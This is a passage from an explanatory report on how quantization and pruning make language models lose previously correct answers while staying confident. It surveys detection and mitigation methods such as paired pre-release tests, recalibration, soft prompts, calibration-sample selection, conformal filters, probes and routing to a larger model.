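For the 4-bit Llama on PopQA, the last term is at most 0.058. If a right answer is worth 1 cent and a wrong one costs 4 cents, compression has to save up to 0.29 cents per question. If a wrong answer costs $100, compression has to save up to about $5.80 per question, which is far more than it costs to run a model of this size.

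Llama got about 7,400 of every 10,000 PopQA questions wrong even before compression, so losing another 580 answers raises the number of errors by no more than 8%. For anyone who relies on its memory for obscure facts without checking, the base model's own errors are a much bigger problem than the ones compression adds. Added errors matter more on questions that the base model usually gets right, because people have more reason to trust it there.

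Many systems use retrieval, which means they search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt instead of relying on the model's memory. This can supply a fact that the compressed model no longer recalls, if the search finds the right document and the model reads it correctly. Even with the answers in its prompts, the pruned Qwen model that Wen and colleagues tested did much worse than the original in Swahili, though almost as well in English. The model that wrote the wrong unit also had the trial report in its prompt. Retrieval doesn't prevent such errors, but it gives the reader a source to check the answer against.

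## How can confidently wrong answers be found and reduced?

A developer can find lost answers before release by running the base and compressed models on the same questions. Correcting those answers, or keeping them from users, is harder. Researchers have tried recalibration, learned prompts, different compression samples and filters that withhold uncertain answers. None of their studies reports results for lost answers separately, so readers have to infer how well these methods work on lost answers from results on all errors.

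### A paired test before release

The test needs free-text questions with known answers, preferably from the field in which people will use the model. The developer would then:

1. Run the base model twice, to see how many answers change without compression.
2. Run the compressed model with the same prompt and software, always taking the most probable token.
3. Sort the questions into retained answers, lost answers, gained answers and errors that both models make.
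4. Record both models' raw confidence in every answer, and fit any recalibration curve on a separate set of questions.
5. Read a sample of the most confident lost answers, in case the marking rule has rejected correct ones.

The main comparison is between confidence on lost answers and on retained ones. It needs more questions than an accuracy test, because lost answers are a small share of the total. With m lost and n retained answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about

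√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

The 4-bit Llama lost 58 answers and retained 202 per 1,000 PopQA questions. At those rates, a sample of 1,000 questions would give AUROC a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08, too wide to distinguish 0.55 from 0.60. With 10,000 questions, the margin would be about ±0.03.

A test for a change in accuracy can't replace this comparison. The usual choice for paired answers, McNemar's test, calculates

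(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained)

and treats values above 3.84 as significant at the 5% level. With 60 answers lost and 50 gained, the result is only 0.9, so the test would give no warning of the losses.

Some evidence suggests that developers can predict what a model will lose under compression without testing it. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) applied seven methods of compression or disturbance to eight models and scored them on 16 tasks. It found that, for short answers, what compression removes is predictable before deployment. But the order in which abilities failed did not hold for long answers, and under GPTQ it did not carry over from one model to another. Because GPTQ is widely used, results from one model are a poor substitute for testing the next.

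A useful release report would give accuracy before and after compression, the loss rate, and the median confidence on lost answers, retained answers and shared errors. It would also give the number of lost answers with confidence above the threshold users are likely to set. It would include both raw and recalibrated expected calibration error (ECE), so that readers can recognize when a low ECE comes from collapse.

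### Why recalibration can't pick out lost answers

Recalibration requires the fewest resources of any remedy and can correct confidence that is too high on average, but it can't restore a lost answer. Temperature scaling, for example, doesn't change which option is most probable, so a wrong answer that has replaced the right one stays in first place. Yang, Hou and colleagues make the same point about decisions that change under quantization.

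A rising recalibration curve also can't separate lost answers from retained ones. Suppose a lost answer has a raw confidence of 0.85 and a retained one has 0.80. Whatever the shape of the curve, the lost answer's adjusted confidence will be at least as high as the retained answer's. Any threshold that blocks the lost answer therefore blocks the retained one too. For a strictly rising curve f,

f(c) ≥ t exactly when c ≥ f⁻¹(t)

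A threshold on adjusted confidence therefore lets through the same answers as some threshold on raw confidence. Recalibration helps the operator by showing what accuracy to expect at each threshold, but it doesn't give a filter any new way to choose between answers.

Temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence when they have more than two possible answers. Suppose one question has two candidates at 0.51 and 0.49, and another has a leading candidate at 0.55 and nine others at 0.05 each. At a temperature of 2, confidence in the first answer stays near 0.5, but confidence in the second falls to 0.27. Higher temperatures can therefore move near ties up the ranking. Since many lost answers are probably near ties, this could make them harder to filter out.

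Combining several confidence measures doesn't necessarily predict errors better than using one. Khan and T fitted a formula to predict errors from entropy, the highest option probability, and the gap between the two highest option probabilities. On the small Qwen3-0.6B model, the formula had an AUROC of 0.682, the same as entropy alone. All three measures are calculated from the same set of probabilities, so they contain largely the same information.

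Using a separate curve for each popularity group can change the ranking, because it adds information about the question. This would correct the errors that arise when head and tail facts share one curve, but the ranking within each group would stay the same.

### Training a prompt for the compressed model

Zhong and colleagues, who found a calibration gap in 4-bit models, tried to close it with a "soft prompt". A model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt adds a few more lists, which don't have to correspond to real words. Training adjusts only the numbers in these added lists and leaves the compressed weights unchanged.

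Zhong and colleagues chose the numbers e₁ to e_k that minimize

L = −Σ log P(tᵢ₊₁ | q, e₁, …, e_k, t₁, …, tᵢ)

where q is the question and the t's are the tokens of the training text. Each training example contained a question, the right answer, a model's response and a score for whether that response was right. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and CommonsenseQA, with at most 4,000 examples from each.

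Calibration error fell in 38 of 48 measurements. It fell in all 16 for Mistral, but the results for Qwen depended on how confidence was measured. With stated confidence, Qwen's errors fell by 35% to 53%. With the probability of "yes" when Qwen was asked whether an answer was correct, upper bound calibration error (UBCE) rose by 40% to 53%. The Brier score for the same four comparisons changed much less, from a 15% fall to a 5% rise. UBCE can give better scores to extreme confidence, so it may exaggerate how much worse Qwen became.

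The soft prompt's effect on wrong answers also varied with the compression method. In one comparison on ARC-Challenge, it lowered average stated confidence in wrong answers from 0.86 to 0.21 for a model compressed with the bitsandbytes library, but only from 0.85 to 0.74 for the GPTQ version. Zhong and colleagues also report higher confidence in right answers, but they measured that with the "yes" probability rather than stated confidence, so the two results don't show that either measure became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

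Unlike a recalibration curve, a soft prompt can change both the answers and their ranking, so it could restore lost answers or lower confidence in their replacements. The training and test questions came from the same two collections, so it is unclear whether a soft prompt does this for facts outside the training data, and the improvement could partly reflect practice on those kinds of questions. Training a soft prompt for the uncompressed model as well would show how much of the gain is related to compression.

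The theory behind the method also doesn't guarantee better calibration. Zhong and colleagues prove that calibration error can't exceed the negative log-probability of the right answer, and they train the prompt to reduce that limit. But the error doesn't have to fall when the limit does, and Qwen's results suggest that sometimes it doesn't.

### Choosing the compression sample to preserve uncertainty

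Another approach is to do less damage in the first place. GPTQ relies on a compression sample, and the choice of sample affects which behaviour survives. Yang, Hou and colleagues filled part of the sample with questions on which the original model's top two options were close. They scored each candidate question by

doubt = 1 − (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest option probabilities. Options at 0.48 and 0.45 give a doubt score of 0.97, while options at 0.90 and 0.05 give 0.15. The method thus targets the near ties that compression reverses most easily.

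Yang, Hou and colleagues started with 512 candidate questions from ARC-Challenge and 512 from SQuAD 2.0, where the model had to decide whether a passage contained the answer. They mixed the most doubtful questions with ordinary text or random questions, then ran GPTQ as usual. The method takes some extra work before compression but doesn't slow down the finished model.

The best mix depended on the goal. A sample with 75% doubtful questions best preserved the original's decisions about whether a passage contained an answer. On ordinary multiple-choice tests, a 50% mix or a sample chosen by a single measure, such as entropy, worked better. The standard scores were less encouraging. The table shows how often the compressed model did worse than the original across 72 combinations of model and test.

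| 4-bit compression | Lower accuracy | Higher ECE | Higher Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 | 84.7% | 66.7% | 81.9% |
| GPTQ, web text from C4 | 83.3% | 65.3% | 77.8% |
| GPTQ, random questions and answers | 83.3% | 61.1% | 86.1% |
| GPTQ, Wikipedia text | 76.4% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| GPTQ, 50% doubtful questions | 79.2% | 58.3% | 80.6% |
| GPTQ, 75% doubtful questions | 80.6% | 62.5% | 83.3% |

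Plain Wikipedia text did at least as well as either doubtful mix on accuracy and ECE. These figures show how often a score got worse, not by how much, so many tiny losses would make a method look bad. The method is also designed to reproduce the original model's behaviour, including its confident errors, so it may not improve calibration even if it works perfectly.

Making the compressed model copy the original is still the right aim for preventing lost answers. All the published tests use fixed answer options. An experiment on factual recall is still missing. It would include doubtful questions about people and places in the sample and measure the loss rate on other free-text questions.

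### Filters with a limit on errors

A method called conformal risk control can set a filter's confidence threshold to keep the error rate among displayed answers below a chosen limit. Using marked test questions, it counts the errors among the answers that pass each possible threshold and calculates the highest plausible error rate. It then picks the most permissive threshold for which that rate is within the limit.

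If n answers pass without a single error, the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With a 10% limit, the method therefore needs at least 29 answers even if all of them are right.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tested this on four-option ARC-Challenge questions at three precisions, with a new threshold for each precision. The table gives averages over 500 random splits of the questions.

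| Model | Questions answered at 16 / 8 / 4 bits | Errors among displayed answers at 16 / 8 / 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% / 81.3% / 75.6% | 7.0% / 7.0% / 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% / 70.2% / 61.8% | 6.7% / 6.8% / 6.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4% / 20.7% / 5.8% | 5.4% / 4.5% / 2.5% |

The average error rate stayed below 10% everywhere, but users of the 4-bit models got fewer answers. For Llama, the number of right answers displayed per 100 questions fell from about 65 to 58, although accuracy without the filter fell by only 3 points. For Gemma, it fell from about 28 to 6. Accuracy alone would greatly understate how many right answers users of such a system lose to compression.

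The method was less reliable on individual splits than on average. It is supposed to exceed its error limit in at most 5% of splits, but it did so in 8% to 15%. Most of this problem was present before compression, when the figure was 9% to 11%. The researchers attribute it to the small number of questions available for setting the threshold.

The study doesn't report what happens if someone keeps the 16-bit threshold for a 4-bit model, though it advises against doing so. In a related test with Qwen, when the prompt changed to ask for written reasoning, 20.3% of the answers that passed the old threshold were wrong. A new threshold reduced this to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Quantization may change confidence less than a new prompt does, so this test shows that reusing a threshold can be risky but doesn't estimate the error rate for a 4-bit model.

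A threshold can also fail when users ask harder questions than the ones used to set it. When the share of hard questions rose from a third to a half, the uncompressed Qwen exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, and Llama in 32%. Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions brought both figures to zero. A system that answers factual questions could similarly use separate thresholds for well-known and obscure subjects, if each group has enough marked questions.

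An overall error limit doesn't distinguish errors caused by compression from errors the base model already made. If 7 of every 100 displayed answers are wrong, all 7 could be on questions that the base model answered correctly. The method might also help little on a test as hard as PopQA, where the uncompressed Llama is wrong 74% of the time. On a harder multiple-choice test, two of the models had error rates above 56% and answered no questions, because no threshold could meet the 10% limit.

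Marking errors also make filters withhold more answers. When the researchers deliberately mismarked 5% of the test questions, the share of questions that Qwen answered fell from 84.9% to 56.6%. A marking rule that rejects correct answers because of their wording could therefore make a filter withhold many good answers.

### Combining confidence with other signals

A filter has to withhold fewer answers when its score ranks them better. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested several scores on trivia and medical questions, using four uncompressed models with 3 to 8 billion weights. One score was the average negative log-probability per token. It ranks answers in exactly the reverse order of the raw sequence confidence that Wu and colleagues measured, because a higher score means less certainty.

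Another score, semantic entropy, requires several sampled answers to the same question. A program groups answers with the same meaning and measures how evenly the probability is spread over the groups. The score is zero if all the answers have the same meaning, so it misses errors that the model keeps repeating. For this reason, many of Qwen3-4B's wrong trivia answers had a semantic entropy of almost zero.

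Phillips and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the model's answer will be right. The probe had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for Qwen on trivia (0.888 against 0.844) but a lower one for Llama 3.2 3B (0.813 against 0.884). Combining the probe with entropy generally worked better than using either alone. On biomedical questions, filters that used both could bring the error rate of Ministral 8B down to 15% without withholding nearly all its answers, which filters based only on entropy couldn't do.

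The combination was less helpful on the hardest medical questions, where it didn't reliably improve on semantic entropy. The probe also needs labeled answers for training, and its creators did not test it on compressed models. Compression shifts a model's internal values, so a developer would probably have to train a new probe for each compressed copy. The paired test would supply the labels. It would also let the developer train a more specific probe to tell lost answers from retained ones, which nobody appears to have tried.

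Sampling could be especially useful for lost answers when the wrong answer is only slightly more probable than the right one. In the earlier example, the first token of a three-token wrong name was barely more probable than the correct token. The wrong name had a sequence confidence of 0.76, but only about 43% of samples would contain the whole name. The disagreement between samples would show that there was a likely alternative, which the length-adjusted score obscures. If each token of the wrong name had a probability of 0.99, nearly every sample would repeat the name, and sampling would not help detect the error.

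*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) tests a sampling method on models at several levels of quantization. The method estimates how sensitive each sampled answer's probability is to small disturbances, adjusts the more sensitive probabilities, and calculates a form of semantic entropy. Across 116 experiments, the researchers report that it detected errors consistently better than earlier methods, and they describe it as reliable on quantized models. However, it looks for errors that vary from one sample to the next, so it could miss a wrong answer that the model consistently gives in place of the lost one. An AUROC over all errors also doesn't show how many lost answers the method catches.

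### Asking a second copy, or asking again

People who run models locally often have the same model at two precisions. Khan and T tested whether disagreement between the copies can reveal errors. They had an 8-bit copy of a small Qwen3 model answer 8,398 multiple-choice questions, then scored each answer by the probability that each lower-precision copy gave to the other options. They compared this with asking the 8-bit copy again after moving each option one place along the list.

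The table gives results on the half of the questions that Khan and T kept aside for testing. Cost is the extra weight data the computer has to read, where 1 is the amount read in a full pass of the 8-bit model.

| Error score | Extra cost | AUROC, 0.6B model | AUROC, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit answer | 0 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with a 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 0.684 | 0.766 |
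| Disagreement after reordering the options | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.809 |

Using a second precision added almost nothing. Its score correlated closely with entropy (0.83), presumably because the two copies have nearly the same weights and so make many of the same mistakes. Copies at 4 bits were worse at detecting errors, and random noise of a similar size worked about as well as rounding.

Reordering the options raised AUROC by about 0.05 on the smaller model and 0.04 on the larger one. It can also catch very confident errors. When asked to identify a characteristic of a developed country, the 8-bit and 6-bit copies assigned probabilities of 0.972 and 0.961 to the same wrong option. After reordering, the 8-bit copy assigned that option only 0.294, so its earlier confidence had apparently depended on the option's position.

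Free-text questions have no options to reorder. Rephrasing the question might have a similar effect, but this study didn't test that. It also provides little evidence about lost answers, because the 8-bit copy lost few. Its answers differed from the 16-bit original's on 5.0% of questions and it was almost as accurate, so at most about 2.6% of the questions had lost answers. The 8-bit copy was wrong on about half of all questions, so no more than roughly one error in 20 was a lost answer.

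### Passing questions to another model

When a larger model is available, a system can send it the questions on which the smaller one is uncertain. Khan and T used the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 as a backup for the 0.6-billion-parameter one. Sending the larger model the 20% of questions with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 49.5% to 53.9%. Choosing 20% at random gave 53.0%, so entropy helped only slightly. Choosing by the reordering score gave 56.7%, but calculating that score required a second pass on every question. With the same total computation, a system could skip that pass, send 51% of the questions by entropy and reach 61.3%.

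The backup could also be the original model, running on a server while the compressed copy runs on a phone or laptop. By definition, the original answers every lost question correctly. But sending it the questions the compressed copy is least confident about may be the wrong policy, because neither model can answer many of them.

Consider again the compressed model that gave 100 answers at 0.6 confidence, 30 of them lost, and 100 at 0.1, of which 10 were lost. Sending the 100 least confident questions to the original would recover 10 right answers. Sending the other 100 would recover 30, assuming in both cases that the original also gets right everything the compressed model does. In general, the average gain in accuracy from passing on a question is

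chance that compression lost the answer − chance that it gained the answer

A developer could use the paired test to estimate both chances at each confidence level, then send the original model the questions at the levels where the difference is largest. For the 4-bit Llama on PopQA, those might be the middle levels, since the lost answers had median confidence of 0.50 to 0.60. This is an untested inference. The method also needs the original model, so it won't work for people who compress a model because they can't run or access the full version.

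### Retrieval and training to abstain

None of the studies above measured how many lost answers retrieval restores. To measure this, researchers could take the lost questions from a paired test, add a passage that contains the answer to each, and record the compressed model's accuracy and confidence. Adding passages to the retained questions too would show whether retrieval turns some right answers wrong.

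A system that searches only when the model's confidence is low would miss many lost answers, because the model's confidence on them is above one half. A system that searches only when the subject is obscure would miss lost answers about famous subjects, and on PopQA the compressed models usually lost a larger share of answers about famous subjects than about obscure ones. Searching for every question avoids both problems but takes more time and computation.

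Developers could also train the compressed model to say "I don't know" when it has lost an answer. Models can learn to decline when a program shortens a long prompt and removes the passage they need, because they can detect from the input that the passage is missing. This success may not carry over to compressed weights, because weight compression leaves the question unchanged and the model would have to detect the loss from its own internal values.

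The paired test could again supply training examples, with "I don't know" as the target for lost questions and the original answer for retained ones. But a model could memorize which training questions to decline, or become more reluctant to answer everything. Evaluation would therefore need new questions and a count of the retained answers the model now withholds. Training a probe first would take less compute. If this classifier can't distinguish lost from retained answers using the compressed model's internal values, training the model to abstain on the lost ones is less likely to work.
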